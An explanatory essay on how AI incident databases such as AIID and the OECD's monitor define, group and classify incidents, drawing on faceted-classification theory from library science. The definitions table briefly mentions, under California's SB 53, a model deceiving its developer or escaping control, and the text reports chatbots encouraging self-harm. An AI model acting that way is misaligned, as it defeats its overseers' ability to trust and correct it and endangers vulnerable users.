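# Designing classification schemes for AI incident databases that annotators apply consistently

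## What is an AI incident database, and what does classifying an incident involve?

An AI incident database is a public collection of events in which an AI system contributed to harming someone, or nearly did. Typical entries describe a wrongful arrest after a false facial-recognition match, or a robotaxi that drove into a flooded road, and link to news stories, court filings or official notices about the event. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) credits systematic incident monitoring with safety improvements in aviation, nuclear power and health care. AI has no comparable official register. The European Union's AI Act requires some companies to report serious incidents to the authorities, but the authorities do not have to publish these reports. Public knowledge of AI incidents therefore comes mostly from journalists, and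 from the people and organisations that collect their stories.

To see which harms are growing, someone has to sort the database's entries into categories and count them, and the counts depend on how that person sorts. If a colleague would have classified the same entries differently, an apparent increase in a harm may reflect how annotators classify incidents as much as a change in the incidents themselves.

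### The main databases

The AI Incident Database (AIID) dates from November 2020, according to *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The Responsible AI Collaborative runs it. Anyone may submit an article or other document. Human editors decide whether it describes an incident, write a short neutral summary, and name the companies, people and systems involved. The incident numbers on AIID's page *Large language model developers* had reached 1836 by late November 2026, but the database holds fewer incidents than its highest number suggests because editors merge duplicates and retire numbers. AIID also hosts three classification schemes for sorting incidents in more detail. The outside groups that contributed the schemes are responsible for them, according to AIID's *List of taxonomies*. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues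 (2026) observe in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* that in practice none of the schemes covers the full database.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, uses software for nearly all the work on its AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM). *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes the procedure. The news service Event Registry, which processes over 150,000 articles a day, supplies clusters of stories that mention AI. Language models from OpenAI label each cluster an incident, a hazard (a danger that has not yet done harm) or unrelated. They then label each article in the cluster, and the cluster's final label is the most common one among its articles. Another model fills in the type of harm, the severity, the country and the people affected.

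Automated collection produces far more entries than human editors can. The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* (AIM) listed about 18,935 incidents and hazards in November 2026, some 1,900 more than in mid-September. Editors at the AI Incident Database (AIID) added 148 records in May, June and July combined (Atherton, 2026, *AI Incident Roundup*). These totals are not directly comparable, though. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) combined the public databases for the years since 2016. After they removed AIM's hazards and merged duplicates, 6,129 incidents from AIM remained.

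They also drew on the AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies (AIAAIC) Repository. Charlie Pownall founded it in 2019, according to beSpacific's *AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies initiative*. The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* describes it as a private project that grew into an open resource, independent of government and industry. Its scope is wider than AIID's because it can include public controversies over algorithms. The public can submit cases, and AIAAIC's *Report an AI, algorithmic or automation incident or controversy* says they will be reviewed against a user guide. People curate the collection by hand. Allmendinger and colleagues found 2,872 distinct incidents across AIID and AIAAIC but did not give a separate figure for each.

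The MIT AI Incident Tracker takes all its reports from AIID and classifies them with a language-model pipeline built by the company Arcola AI. The pipeline assigns each incident a type of risk, a cause, a severity and several other labels. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* reports 1,600 incidents. The Tracker uses models because nobody has time to review every incident carefully. The Initiative asks readers to treat the resulting trends as indicative.

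### Harm, near harm and hazard

Whether an event counts as an AI incident can depend on how "incident" is defined. In a fictional case, a caller uses an AI tool to clone the voice of a bank customer's relative and persuades the customer to transfer money, but a bank employee becomes suspicious and stops the payment before any money leaves the account.

The definitions that Sidhu and colleagues collected divide on exactly this point.

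| Source | Term | What it requires | Does near harm count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIID | Incident | Alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment, with an AI system implicated | Yes |
| OECD, for AIM | Incident | An AI system's development, use or malfunction leads, directly or indirectly, to harm to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of rights, or harm to property, communities or the environment | No; such events are hazards |
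| AIAAIC | Incident | A sudden event that becomes public as a disruption, loss, emergency or crisis, and causes or could cause harm | Yes |
| EU AI Act | Serious incident | Death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights obligations, or serious harm to property or the environment | No |
| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incident | One of four events involving the most advanced models, such as loss of control that causes death or injury | In one case: a model deceives its developer in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk |

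The OECD defines a hazard as an event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to an incident. AIID uses a narrower term, "issue", for harm that has yet to occur or come to light, and counts near harm as an incident. Atherton and McGregor (2026) explain in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* that near harm requires a chain of events that could readily have ended badly and something outside the AI system that broke the chain. It is near harm when a worker cuts the power to a dangerous robot, but usually not when the robot detects its own fault and shuts down. The guide also classes a voice-cloning scam that a bank employee interrupts as near harm, provided the sources document both the chain of events and the intervention.

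So the stopped payment is an incident in AIID. Under the OECD's wording it looks like a hazard, because nobody lost any property. But a careful reader could still classify it as an incident, because copying the relative's voice without permission may violate that person's rights, and the OECD's list of harms includes violations of rights.

Real events fall into the same gap. In September 2026, police in Quilmes, Argentina, raided the home of a 15-year-old who had used ChatGPT to plan an attack on a school. AIID lists the case as Incident 1688, but the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* (AIM) labels it a hazard, on the ground that detection averted the harm. AIM gives the same label to a bank chief executive's speech about possible job losses, so a count of its hazards mixes foiled plots with forecasts. The distinction can also be hard to apply within AIM. An entry from the same day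 concerns Anthropic blocking attempts to use its models for weapons development. AIM's language model labelled it an incident, on the ground that the propaganda and surveillance described in the article had already done harm. That may be a fair reading, but another annotator could just as fairly have labelled it a hazard because the attempts were blocked.

### From a news article to a chart

Suppose a local newspaper covers the cloned-voice call and a reader submits the article to AIID. The article is now a **report**, one source document with its own author, date and text. An editor searches for an existing entry about the call and, finding none, opens a **record**, which is the database's own account of the event, with a title, a date and a description of about 500 characters. When a second newspaper covers the call and the police issue a warning, the editor attaches both documents to the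 same record, following rules for splitting and merging that raise difficulties of their own. AIID held 5,499 reports on 1,366 incidents in March 2026, according to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). Report counts largely reflect press attention. The average is about four reports per record, but the number varies widely, and the record on a school shooting in British Columbia has 45.

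Prose descriptions of incidents can't be tallied directly, so a classification **scheme** supplies fixed terms for them. Most published schemes are called taxonomies. A scheme consists of **facets**, each covering a single aspect described in every record, and each facet has **categories**, the values it can take. In the MIT scheme, for example, intent is a facet with the categories intentional, unintentional and other. The **annotator**, a person or a language model, picks the category using a **codebook**, which contains written definitions, rules for doubtful cases, and examples. Allmendinger and colleagues wrote their codebook before coding began and gave it to two Claude models, the larger of which had to support every label with a quotation and an explanation.

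An annotator using the MIT scheme would probably mark the stopped payment as intentional and file it under "fraud, scams and targeted manipulation". The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Taxonomy* rates the severity of each type of harm from negligible to catastrophic, and negligible includes incidents with no reported harm of that type. The stopped payment would most likely be rated negligible for financial loss, the same rating given to incidents that had nothing to do with money.

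Software then totals the records by category and year, so the phone call adds one to the fraud count for 2026. The MIT AI Risk Initiative uses totals like these to report that the share of incidents involving fraud and scams rose every year between 2021 and 2025. Readers can't tell from these totals whether a payment was stopped or an account was emptied. AIID also includes completed frauds, such as one in which a resident of Indore, India, reportedly lost about $2,000 to an AI-generated voice impersonating a relative.

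### Fraud, misuse, near miss or financial harm?

If a few people label the stopped call in a word or two, their answers are likely to include "fraud," "misuse," "near miss" and "financial harm." All four are correct because each describes a different aspect of the incident. "Fraud" describes what the caller was doing. "Misuse" describes how AI was involved. A person used the tool for a bad purpose, though it may have worked as its makers intended. "Near miss" describes the outcome, and "financial harm" describes the kind of loss at stake. If a scheme puts all four in one list and allows one choice, four careful annotators can choose four different labels, and asking them to be more careful will not help. If the scheme has a separate facet for each aspect, every annotator can record all four.

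Some disagreements remain after that fix. Annotators can differ on whether financial harm requires an actual loss of money, and on whether the harmed party is the customer, the bank, or the relative whose voice the caller copied. The definition of "deployer" also varies between codebooks. Atherton and McGregor include attackers who intentionally use a system, so the caller counts as a deployer under AIID's rules. Allmendinger and colleagues follow the EU AI Act and exclude people who use a system privately, so the caller may well not count under theirs.

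The sources may also leave the facts unsettled. AIID's titles often include "reportedly" or "purportedly" because some facts can't be confirmed. A frightened person on the phone, for example, can't establish that a voice is synthetic. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2025) reviewed more than 750 incidents and two taxonomies in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, and concluded that this uncertainty is unavoidable. A codebook can't supply facts missing from the news reports, but it can specify what annotators do when the cause or extent of harm is unclear.

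### What people do with the counts

An engineer can learn from a single record how to prevent a repeat, but insurers estimating a risk or officials checking whether a safeguard works generally need numbers. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) lists all three among the uses of incident information. Mengesha and colleagues interviewed people who work on AI risk in government, industry, universities and civil society, and found that they consistently wanted to know which harms are becoming more frequent or more severe.

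Several publications already draw on incident databases. Booth (2026) used AIID to report in *Time* that incidents rose 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, and that the first ten months of 2025 had already exceeded the 2024 total. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* charts the same database's yearly figures. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts AIM's entries into 14 themes and describes which are gaining or losing coverage. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), the 2026 World Disasters Report drew on the MIT tracker's classifications.

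Yearly totals depend on what enters a database and how its editors draw the boundaries of an incident. Claims about a particular kind of harm also depend on the labels. For example, Allmendinger and colleagues compared incidents with the risks that companies disclose to American investors. They found that the disclosures covered the risk type of 67% of system failures but only 2% of harms to society, such as damage to the information ecosystem. This comparison depends on annotators having distinguished those risk types from each other.

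Incident counts depend on agreement, the degree to which independent annotators assign the same categories to the same records. Suppose one annotator files cloned-voice calls under fraud and another files them under misinformation. A change of staff or language model can then change the fraud count for a given year even if the number of calls stays the same. Atherton and McGregor caution that the incident counts on AIID's pages for companies and other entities reflect current tagging practice and may change after a clean-up.

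Agreement between annotators is not enough to make a count usable. Two annotators can make the same mistake, and two runs of one language model are especially likely to. If both always label a stopped payment as money lost, they agree perfectly and the total for financial losses is too high. Even correct labels describe only the events that reached the database. Mengesha and colleagues point out that a raw count combines how willing people are to report, how much AI is in use and how often its use does harm. NASA gives a similar warning about its voluntary aviation reports, and *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) notes that they cannot be used to work out a total frequency or a stable trend. Among the 148 records that AIID added between May and July 2026, at least 15 concern Kosovo. Atherton explains that he had noticed manipulated videos around an election there and worked backwards through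 the local press. Annotators could agree on every label in those 15 records, and the count would still be very weak evidence of how Kosovo compares with countries where nobody searched.

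## What counts as one incident?

Suppose a database holds 60 records of various harms, none of them misinformation, and someone then releases 40 fake videos of politicians over a month. One editor treats the videos as a single campaign and opens one record, while another opens a record for each video. Both label their records as misinformation, but misinformation makes up less than 2% of the database with the first editor's record and 40% with the second editor's. Better category definitions can't fix this, because the editors disagreed about what counts as one incident before either chose a category. Sidhu and colleagues list as unsolved the questions of when an incident begins and ends and whether a recurring failure is one incident or many.

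Editors have to decide whether an event belongs in the database and, if so, whether it needs its own record. AIID's October 2026 guide has rules for both decisions.

### Does the event belong?

Atherton and McGregor give editors five questions. The stopped voice-cloning payment passes all of them if the sources are good enough:

1. Is there a specific event? A general rise in voice-cloning fraud would fail, but one call to one customer passes.
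2. Can the editor identify an AI system? The product can remain unknown as long as the source establishes that the caller used AI.
3. Did the AI help to cause the harm?
4. Was there harm, or a credible near harm?
5. Is the evidence adequate? At least one source must support the essentials, and the editor must be able to express any doubt without turning the record into speculation.

To answer the guide's third question, editors apply a but-for test, asking whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI system. The AI need not be the main cause. But editors can't observe what would have happened without it. Fraudsters were impersonating relatives by phone long before voice cloning, so an editor has to guess whether this customer would have believed an ordinary impostor.

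The fourth question applies the near-harm rule, which requires that an outside intervention, like the bank employee's, prevented the harm. Failed cyberattacks can also count, but only if a real target came credibly close to harm. Under the guide, editors should not treat every blocked probe as a near miss.

Annotators record events that fail the test as issues or leave them out of the database. An invented citation is normally an issue or a product error if a lawyer catches it in a private draft, and an incident if the lawyer files it with a court. A chatbot outage that draws thousands of complaints isn't an incident unless it had a documented consequence, such as interrupting emergency care.

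### Three borderline cases

The guide works through many examples, and in some of them its own wording leaves room for a different answer.

In one example, a company's AI programme exposes employee data because of ordinary weaknesses in access control. Atherton and McGregor place this outside AIID's scope, since no AI component caused the exposure. A literal but-for test could give the opposite result, because without the AI programme the data might not have been there to expose. A separate rule prevents that result, since an event does not qualify merely because someone collected the data to train AI. Editors can still disagree about where the system ends, because the guide's definition of an AI system can include databases and organisational workflows. An editor who counts the exposed database as part of the system could reasonably argue for opening a record.

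The guide classifies the case of a robot that behaves dangerously until a nearby worker cuts the power as a near harm. But under the guide's definition, an AI system may include its human operators. If the worker's job is to supervise the robot and cut the power, editors may disagree about whether the shutdown was an outside rescue or a safeguard within the system that worked. The same doubt would arise over a safety driver who brakes a self-driving car. I expect this to matter in practice, since careful companies put people in these roles.

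The guide counts a false AI-generated video of a political candidate as an incident if it circulates and prompts an official complaint. Elsewhere, it says that misleading political content is an incident only if it has a documented adverse consequence. Editors could disagree about whether a complaint is such a consequence or only evidence that somebody objected. An editor who wants signs that voters believed the video could leave it out. Another problem is that, of two identical videos, the one whose target complained is more likely to enter the database.

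### One record or several?

Once an event qualifies, the editor looks for an existing record of it. If there is one, the editor adds the new source to that record, even if the source reports more victims, a corrected figure or a lawsuit. In the guide's example, a robotaxi blocks an ambulance and a regulator later investigates. The regulator's notice belongs with the original record.

A separate event can be a **variant** of a known incident if it involves the same AI system and has substantially similar causes and harms. McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022) introduced variants in *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* because each full incident takes editors' time, and a widely used system can repeat the same failure many times. When the system is unknown or the mechanism differs, Atherton and McGregor recommend a looser **related incident** link. They also let editors open a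 new incident where a variant would hide distinct actors, locations or historical significance. The incident count can therefore depend on how significant an editor thinks a repeat is.

A coordinated **campaign** may be one incident if a source presents it as a bounded operation with common actors, tools, targets and aims. An event within the campaign can also have its own record if it is independently documented and useful to look up. The guide warns against a record for every post, which rules out 40 records for the 40 fake videos, but it could allow one for the campaign and one for each of the three videos that were investigated separately. Adding up those four records would count three videos twice. Editors link the campaign to its parts as related incidents, but they use the same link for events that share only an actor or a lawsuit, so software can't rely on it to remove the overlap.

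Some harms do not divide naturally into separate incidents. Paeth and colleagues discuss the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which a discriminatory algorithm contributed to false accusations of fraud against families. It is unclear when the algorithm entered the process, and the harm continued long after the accusations because many children were placed in foster care. AIID has one record for the whole scandal, although a record for each family would arguably fit its definition of an incident. It also has a single record for a federal investigation of Tesla's Autopilot that followed more than a dozen fatal accidents.

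### Twelve records and 110,025 harms

The number of incident records can differ greatly from the number of harms. Mengesha and colleagues tried to count the conversations in which an American user sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm and a chatbot encouraged those thoughts or failed to discourage them. They used a language model to search AIID for matching records and estimate how many instances of harm each one represented. The search found two records for 2024, with an estimated one instance each, and 12 for 2025, with an estimated total of between 10,014 and 110,025 instances.

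Six of the 12 described individual cases of suicide, self-harm or suicidal thoughts. Three reported safety tests in which researchers got chatbots to give harmful replies. The last three were composite accounts. Almost the entire total came from two of these, an OpenAI statement about how many users show signs of suicidal thoughts and an assessment of harmful chatbot personas on several platforms.

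The paper also draws on a search of the OECD's monitor, AIM, and a separate estimate based on usage figures and OpenAI's published data on how its models respond. The measured growth from 2024 to 2025 depends heavily on the unit counted.

| What is counted | 2024 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching AIID records | 2 | 12 | 6-fold |
| AIID records of individual cases | 2 | 6 | 3-fold |
| Instances of harm estimated from the AIID records | 2 | 10,014 to 110,025 | About 5,000-fold to 55,000-fold |
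| Matching AIM entries | 8 | 77 | Nearly 10-fold |
| Individual cases in AIM, without composites and duplicates | 1 | 3 | 3-fold |
| Harmful conversations estimated from usage data | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7-fold |

I would not use the 10,014 to 110,025 figure as an estimate of harm, and Mengesha and colleagues call the database estimates unrepresentative. The total mixes units, because the question was about conversations but each suicide counted as one instance, however many conversations came before it. Also, a user who shows signs of suicidal thoughts has not necessarily received a harmful reply. Finally, by default the model received only a record's title, short description and named parties, which is little information for estimating a number of victims.

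The count of 12 is also uncertain. Under the current guide, failures confined to testing are presumed not to be incidents, and aggregate studies without identifiable cases are classed as issues. An editor who applied those rules strictly to the 12 records might keep only the six individual cases, which would halve the 2025 count with no change in chatbot behavior.

### What should a database count?

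Counting records takes little work, and two people with the same copy of the database will get the same total. But the total gives the same weight to a suicide as to a statement about a platform's entire user base.

Counting events would come closer to what most readers think a chart shows. Editors would have to split reports that combine several events into separate cases, but the sources often lack the detail to do this. Excluding these combined reports makes the count cleaner but leaves out some of the most widespread harms.

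The number of people harmed matters most for judging scale, but it is the number that news reports are least likely to establish. It may also have no clear meaning when the damage is to an election or to public trust. A few records with very large counts would dominate any total, as they did in the self-harm study.

Mengesha and colleagues' software stores a range for each record, which preserves the uncertainty. But when someone adds the ranges up, the total can hide the fact that two records supplied nearly all of it. Records would probably be most useful if each one stated whether it described a single event, a series, a composite or a test, and gave low and high estimates in a named unit such as people or conversations. Charts could then count single events and show the large composites separately. This would take more of the editors' time, and they would still disagree about some of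 the estimates.

### When software draws the boundaries

AIM's 77 entries yielded three individual cases partly because of how the monitor groups news. According to the OECD's description of the method, software compares a summary of each new cluster of stories with those already in AIM and retrieves the ten most similar. A language model then checks whether any of these belong with the new cluster, and if none do, the cluster becomes a new entry. AIM keeps adding articles to an event for four days, and the OECD warns that later articles are likely to become separate events.

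A regulator's notice about the blocked ambulance might arrive months later. AIID's editors would attach it to the existing record, while AIM could easily count it as a second incident. Mengesha and colleagues expect this to affect AIM's totals noticeably, because coverage of an incident often continues for months or years. When Allmendinger and colleagues merged the databases, they used language models to regroup the records and counted later lawsuits and investigations as part of the original incident.

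A small change in the grouping rule can greatly change which reports count as one incident. For *RiskNet*, Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026) trained a model to judge whether two news reports describe the same incident. In an early experiment, if report A matched B and B matched C, they grouped all three as one incident, even if A did not match C. This put more than 260,000 reports into a single incident. They then changed the rule so that a report joins a group only if it matches every report already there. The final dataset has 264,776 reports in 54,386 groups.

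When the software applied the stricter rule to reports that AIID and AIAAIC editors had already sorted into 351 incidents, it produced 476 groups. If the editors' sorting was right, counting those groups would overstate the number of incidents by 36%. The groups still overlapped well with the editors' incidents, with an average score of 0.895 out of 1.

### Can anyone measure agreement on units?

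Whether an event belongs in the database is a yes-or-no decision, so double screening is a natural way to check consistency. Two editors independently judge the same candidate reports, and someone compares their answers before any discussion. The sample has to include rejected reports, because published records alone don't show how often a second editor would have admitted something the first one rejected.

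Agreement on grouping should be measured over pairs of documents, because two editors can count the same number of incidents but group the documents differently. For example, a database might receive two articles about a robotaxi blocking an ambulance, a third article about a later obstruction, and a regulator's notice that mentions both obstructions. One editor groups the notice with the first two articles, and another groups it with the third. Both count two incidents, but they agree on only three of the six pairs of documents. They both put the first two articles together and separate each of those from the third. Chance alone would produce the same level of agreement for these groupings, so kappa is 0.

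Krippendorff's alpha for unitizing measures agreement when annotators mark where units start and end along a continuous line, such as a text or a calendar. If one editor dates an episode from January to June and another from March to December, they overlap for four months and differ for eight. The coefficient is 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ, where Dₒ is the disagreement observed across all such units and Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. It would suit long-running harms like the Dutch scandal, but it is poorly suited to sorting scattered news reports, because reports on one event aren't next to each other on any line.

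No AI incident database appears to have published a figure for how well its editors agree on what counts as one incident, by any of these methods. Zhang and colleagues had two annotators independently sort 2,000 reports into concrete events, general discussion of AI risk and irrelevant news, with a third settling disagreements, but their paper gives no agreement figure for this step. Its score of 0.895 compares software with the editors' groupings, which the paper assumes are correct. The OECD's *Event Registry data* gives accuracy figures that cover detecting incidents but not grouping reports. The model used for detection before November 2024 found 90% of the real incidents in the test set, and 89% of the cases it flagged were real.

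The closest measurement of agreement between people comes from Mengesha and colleagues, who had three or four raters judge whether AIID records matched a question. Average kappa between the human raters was 0.56 for injuries and damage involving autonomous vehicles and 0.68 for chatbots and self-harm. AIID's editors had already set the boundaries of these records. The raters also estimated how many instances of harm each record represented, but the paper doesn't report agreement for those estimates.

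## What does library research teach about building a scheme from facets?

Librarians had trouble with single lists of categories long before anyone collected AI incidents. A book on wooden mask carving in Bali in the 1930s could be shelved with books on masks, woodwork, Bali or the 1930s, but it can go in only one place. Two librarians who understand the book equally well may shelve it differently, just as annotators could file the stopped voice-cloning payment under fraud, misuse, near miss or financial harm. In the twentieth century some librarians began to describe each aspect of a book separately, and librarians have argued ever since about how to choose the aspects.

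### Listing classes or combining them

An **enumerative** scheme lists in advance every class an annotator may assign. If its makers didn't foresee books on Balinese masks, the annotator has to put such a book in the nearest class. A **faceted** scheme has a shorter list for each aspect of an item, and the annotator describes the item by choosing values from each list. Denton (2003), in *How to Make a Faceted Classification and Put It On the Web*, gives the example of wine. A list of every wine would be unmanageably long, but short lists for colour, origin, grape, year, appellation, volume and price can describe any bottle.

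Suppose a scheme has five facets with six categories each. The codebook needs 5 × 6 = 30 definitions, and an annotator can combine one category from each facet in 6⁵ = 7,776 ways. An enumerative scheme would need 7,776 classes to make the same distinctions. Adding a seventh category to one facet takes one more definition and allows 1,296 new combinations.

Even if every incident in AIID had a different combination, more than three-quarters of the 7,776 combinations would be empty, so charts have to use one or two facets at a time. A scheme with only one or two dimensions may not need facets. Denton, following the classification researcher Barbara Kwasnik, recommends a hierarchy or tree for one dimension, a grid for two, and facets for three or more.

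Kwasnik also warned that facets don't express how their values relate to each other. Suppose the record of the stopped payment lists "financial loss" and "violation of rights" as the harms at stake, and "customer" and "relative" as the people affected. A reader can't tell from the labels alone that the money was the customer's and the voice was the relative's.

### From five categories to thirteen

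The Indian librarian S. R. Ranganathan developed the best-known theory of facets and published his Colon Classification in 1933. He got the idea of building subjects from reusable parts from a Meccano set in a London toy shop. He believed five fundamental categories were enough for any subject.

| Category | What it covers | In the book on masks |
|---|---|---|
| Personality | The thing the subject is mainly about | Masks |
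| Matter | What the thing is made of | Wood |
| Energy | What happens to it, or what someone does to it | Carving |
| Space | Where | Bali |
| Time | When | The 1930s |

In Britain, the Classification Research Group took up his method. The group first met in 1952, after a Royal Society conference on the rapid growth of scientific information, according to *Brian Vickery and the Classification Research Group* (Broughton, 2011). The group's 1955 manifesto called for faceted classification to become the basis of all information retrieval.

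The group found five categories too few. Brian Vickery, one of its leading members, proposed a longer list for science and technology. Vanda Broughton, an editor of the Bliss Bibliographic Classification, lists the thirteen categories in its second edition as thing, kind, part, property, material, process, operation, patient, product, by-product, agent, space and time. The "patient" is what an operation acts on, and the "agent" is who or what carries it out. Broughton considered these categories sufficient for almost all areas of knowledge but expected some fields to need categories of their own, such as genre in literature. Vickery's scheme for soil science had eighteen facets.

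Ranganathan's theory was also hard to learn. Hudon, in *Facet*, cites a count of 42 canons, 22 principles and 13 postulates, among other rules. In 1998 Louise Spiteri, who taught library science in Canada, merged his rules with the British group's into a simplified model for students, with seven principles for choosing facets. Most of the examples below come from Lima's *O modelo simplificado para análise facetada de Spiteri a partir de Ranganathan* (2004).

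| Principle | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Differentiation | The facet clearly separates the things it divides | Sex divides people into female and male |
| Relevance | The facet suits the purpose and scope of the scheme | School level suits a scheme about education |
| Ascertainability | Annotators can establish the value | Dog breed is doubtful, because authorities list breeds differently |
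| Permanence | The quality lasts | A Dalmatian stays a Dalmatian |
| Homogeneity | All the values in a facet are of the same kind | Dogs' size and colour need separate lists |
| Mutual exclusivity | Each facet uses only one characteristic, so facets don't overlap | "Large" can't also appear under colour |
| Fundamental categories | Facets come from the subject, since no set fits every subject | Soil science needs a facet for soil layers |

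The rest of the model covers the order of facets, the wording of terms and the codes that stand for them. Order and codes matter mostly for shelves and printed catalogues, but the wording rules also apply to databases. Terms should reflect current usage, and their place in the scheme should make their meaning clear.

### Which rules affect agreement?

A characteristic of division is the property used to split a class. Dividing people by age, for example, gives children, adolescents and adults. If "students" is added to that list, a 15-year-old at school fits two categories, and annotators have to guess which one the scheme's designers intended. Using one characteristic at a time prevents this.

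The categories within a facet should also be mutually exclusive, so that their definitions don't overlap, and jointly exhaustive, so that every case has a place. Age bands of 0–12 and 12–18 overlap at 12, and a list that stops at 18 leaves out adults. Adding "other" makes any list exhaustive, but Denton warns that things are easy to put there and hard to find again. Annotators can also differ over how poorly a case must fit the other categories before they use "other".

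Even with exclusive categories, one item may need several values. Denton's example is a detergent scented with both lavender and ylang ylang. If one annotator records both scents and another records only the stronger one, their records will disagree even though neither misread a definition. The codebook needs a rule for whether to record every value or only the main one.

Vickery wanted each definition to name the larger class and then the feature that sets the category apart from its neighbours. "A child is a person under 13" does both, while "Children are the young" leaves annotators to decide the age limit.

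Relevance to the scheme's purpose affects agreement less directly. Denton's scheme for shoppers uses brand names, but a shop might need manufacturers or distributors. If the codebook doesn't state the purpose, annotators may decide doubtful cases with different uses in mind.

Ascertainability may be the hardest rule to satisfy for records based on news reports. Even if a facet for intent is logically sound, annotators may have to guess its value.

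### Twenty-eight detergents

Denton listed all 28 dish detergents in a local supermarket and sorted their features into facets. The first draft had a facet called "Form", with values such as dishwasher powder and hand-washing liquid. Denton noticed that it mixed two characteristics, the product's physical form and whether a person or a machine does the washing, and split it in two.

Suppose the scheme had instead put both characteristics in a single list and told annotators to choose one category: liquid, gel, gel pack, powder, tablet, for dishwashers, or for washing by hand. Every product would fit two categories. An annotator who chose by form and another who chose by use would disagree on all 28 products, even though they agreed on what every label said. The first would count no hand-washing products and the second 15.

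The supermarket avoided the problem with an enumerative list instead of facets. Its shelves had sections for dishwasher liquids, dishwasher powders, gel packs, tablets and hand-washing liquids, so nobody had to choose between form and use. In Denton's scheme, two ways of washing and five forms give ten combinations, but the shop stocked only six. Six compound classes would have described the stock as fully as the seven facet categories. The problem comes from mixing characteristics, which a carefully divided enumerative scheme can also avoid. Facets become more useful as the number of aspects grows and there are too many compounds to list.

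Separate facets don't settle every case either. Three of the four products in the dishwasher liquids section had "gel" in their names. The shop treated gels as liquids and Denton did not, so annotators would need a rule for gels. Denton also concedes that aromatherapy could belong under scent instead of having its own facet for effects on the user.

### Hjørland's objection

Birger Hjørland, a Danish information scientist, argues in *Facet analysis* that the method consists mainly of logical division and neglects empirical classification, a distinction he takes from the logicians William Parry and Edward Hacker. Logical division starts with a class and splits it into subclasses, while empirical classification starts with individual things or smaller classes and groups them by the properties they share.

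A division can be logically perfect but of little use. Parry and Hacker give the example of sorting animals into weight bands of ten grams. The bands would be exclusive, exhaustive and easy to apply, and two people with a good scale would nearly always agree. But they would be useful for little beyond calculating shipping costs. The philosopher John Stuart Mill had made a similar complaint about Linnaeus, who grouped plants by their numbers of stamens and pistils, even though plants with the same numbers often have little else in common.

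Hjørland also rejects the assumption that reasoning alone can find the right categories. A chemical formula such as H₂O resembles a faceted description because it combines elements from a fixed list, but chemists had to discover that water consists of hydrogen and oxygen. A scheme based on earth, air, fire and water could have been logical but would still have been wrong. Hjørland draws on the philosopher Thomas Kuhn, who argued that scientific revolutions can change the meanings of existing terms. If so, some new subjects won't be combinations of old elements, and a faceted scheme will need rebuilding, as an enumerative one would.

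Hjørland's remaining complaint is that facet theorists recommend arranging subjects in a "helpful order" without a method for testing what helps a particular group of users with a particular task. Vickery reported one test, the first Cranfield experiments, which compared how well different systems retrieved documents. The faceted scheme did worse than the others. Its success rate rose to 83% in a further test with several entries for each topic, and Vickery concluded that improved faceted schemes were no less efficient than other systems. Hjørland wants faceted schemes compared with schemes built by other methods, such as statistical analysis of the literature. The procedure for Denton's detergent scheme ends with testing on users, but Denton skipped that step because there were no users to consult.

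Hjørland (2014), in *Is Facet Analysis Based on Rationalism?*, adds that categories reflect interests and values, so a designer should state whose purposes they serve. A company and people injured by its product might reasonably want to classify the same accidents differently.

### How defenders of facets reply

Defenders answer that facet analysts did look at evidence. Lima reports that Ranganathan designed his scheme after finding that most subjects in five periodicals were compounds. Vickery wrote in 1959 that nobody could group the terms of a new field without first examining its literature, a passage that Hjørland himself quotes. The Classification Research Group also opposed imposing any list of categories mechanically. In *Epistemological and Methodological Eclecticism in the Construction of Knowledge Organization Systems (KOSs)*, Dousa and Ibekwe-SanJuan (2014) found that Vickery's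 method and an earlier one by Julius Otto Kaiser both combined reasoning with observation and practical aims. They argued that this mixture is normal for faceted systems.

*Facet, Facet Analysis and Facet-Analytic Theory* (Raghavan, 2024) offers another reply. It treats facet analysis as a general way to identify the aspects of a subject, independent of Ranganathan's five categories or Vickery's longer list. On this view, finding that five categories are too few isn't evidence against the method. But a method with no fixed categories offers less help in choosing them. Raghavan also concedes that after nearly a century, specialists still don't agree on what "facet" means.

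In 1975 Vickery called the manifesto's ambition "too bold". Broughton replies that history has proved him wrong, pointing to faceted catalogues, thesauri and online shops. Their success is weak evidence for the theory, since both Denton and Hjørland suspect that many web designers rediscovered facets on their own. It does suggest that people find facets convenient for searching, but not that annotators would apply them consistently, because shoppers can find a faceted menu useful even if two employees would have filled it in differently.

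Hjørland accepts that no scheme rests on pure reasoning. He criticizes the tradition more narrowly, for having detailed rules for dividing subjects but hardly any for gathering evidence or testing the result. The replies don't answer this criticism. A designer can learn which terms to include by reading the literature first, but has to test the finished categories with users to see whether they work.

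### When the concepts are still shifting

Ranganathan considered the growth of knowledge a strong argument for facets, because nobody can list subjects that don't exist yet. The argument works well for AI incidents that combine familiar parts in a new way. For example, the first ransom call with a cloned voice needs no new category if the scheme already has categories for synthetic audio, extortion and financial loss. Designers can also extend a scheme by adding facets. Denton shows that adding two, for the object cleaned and the type of cleanser, would extend the detergent scheme to shampoos and window cleaners, though it's doubtful whether mouthwash would fit.

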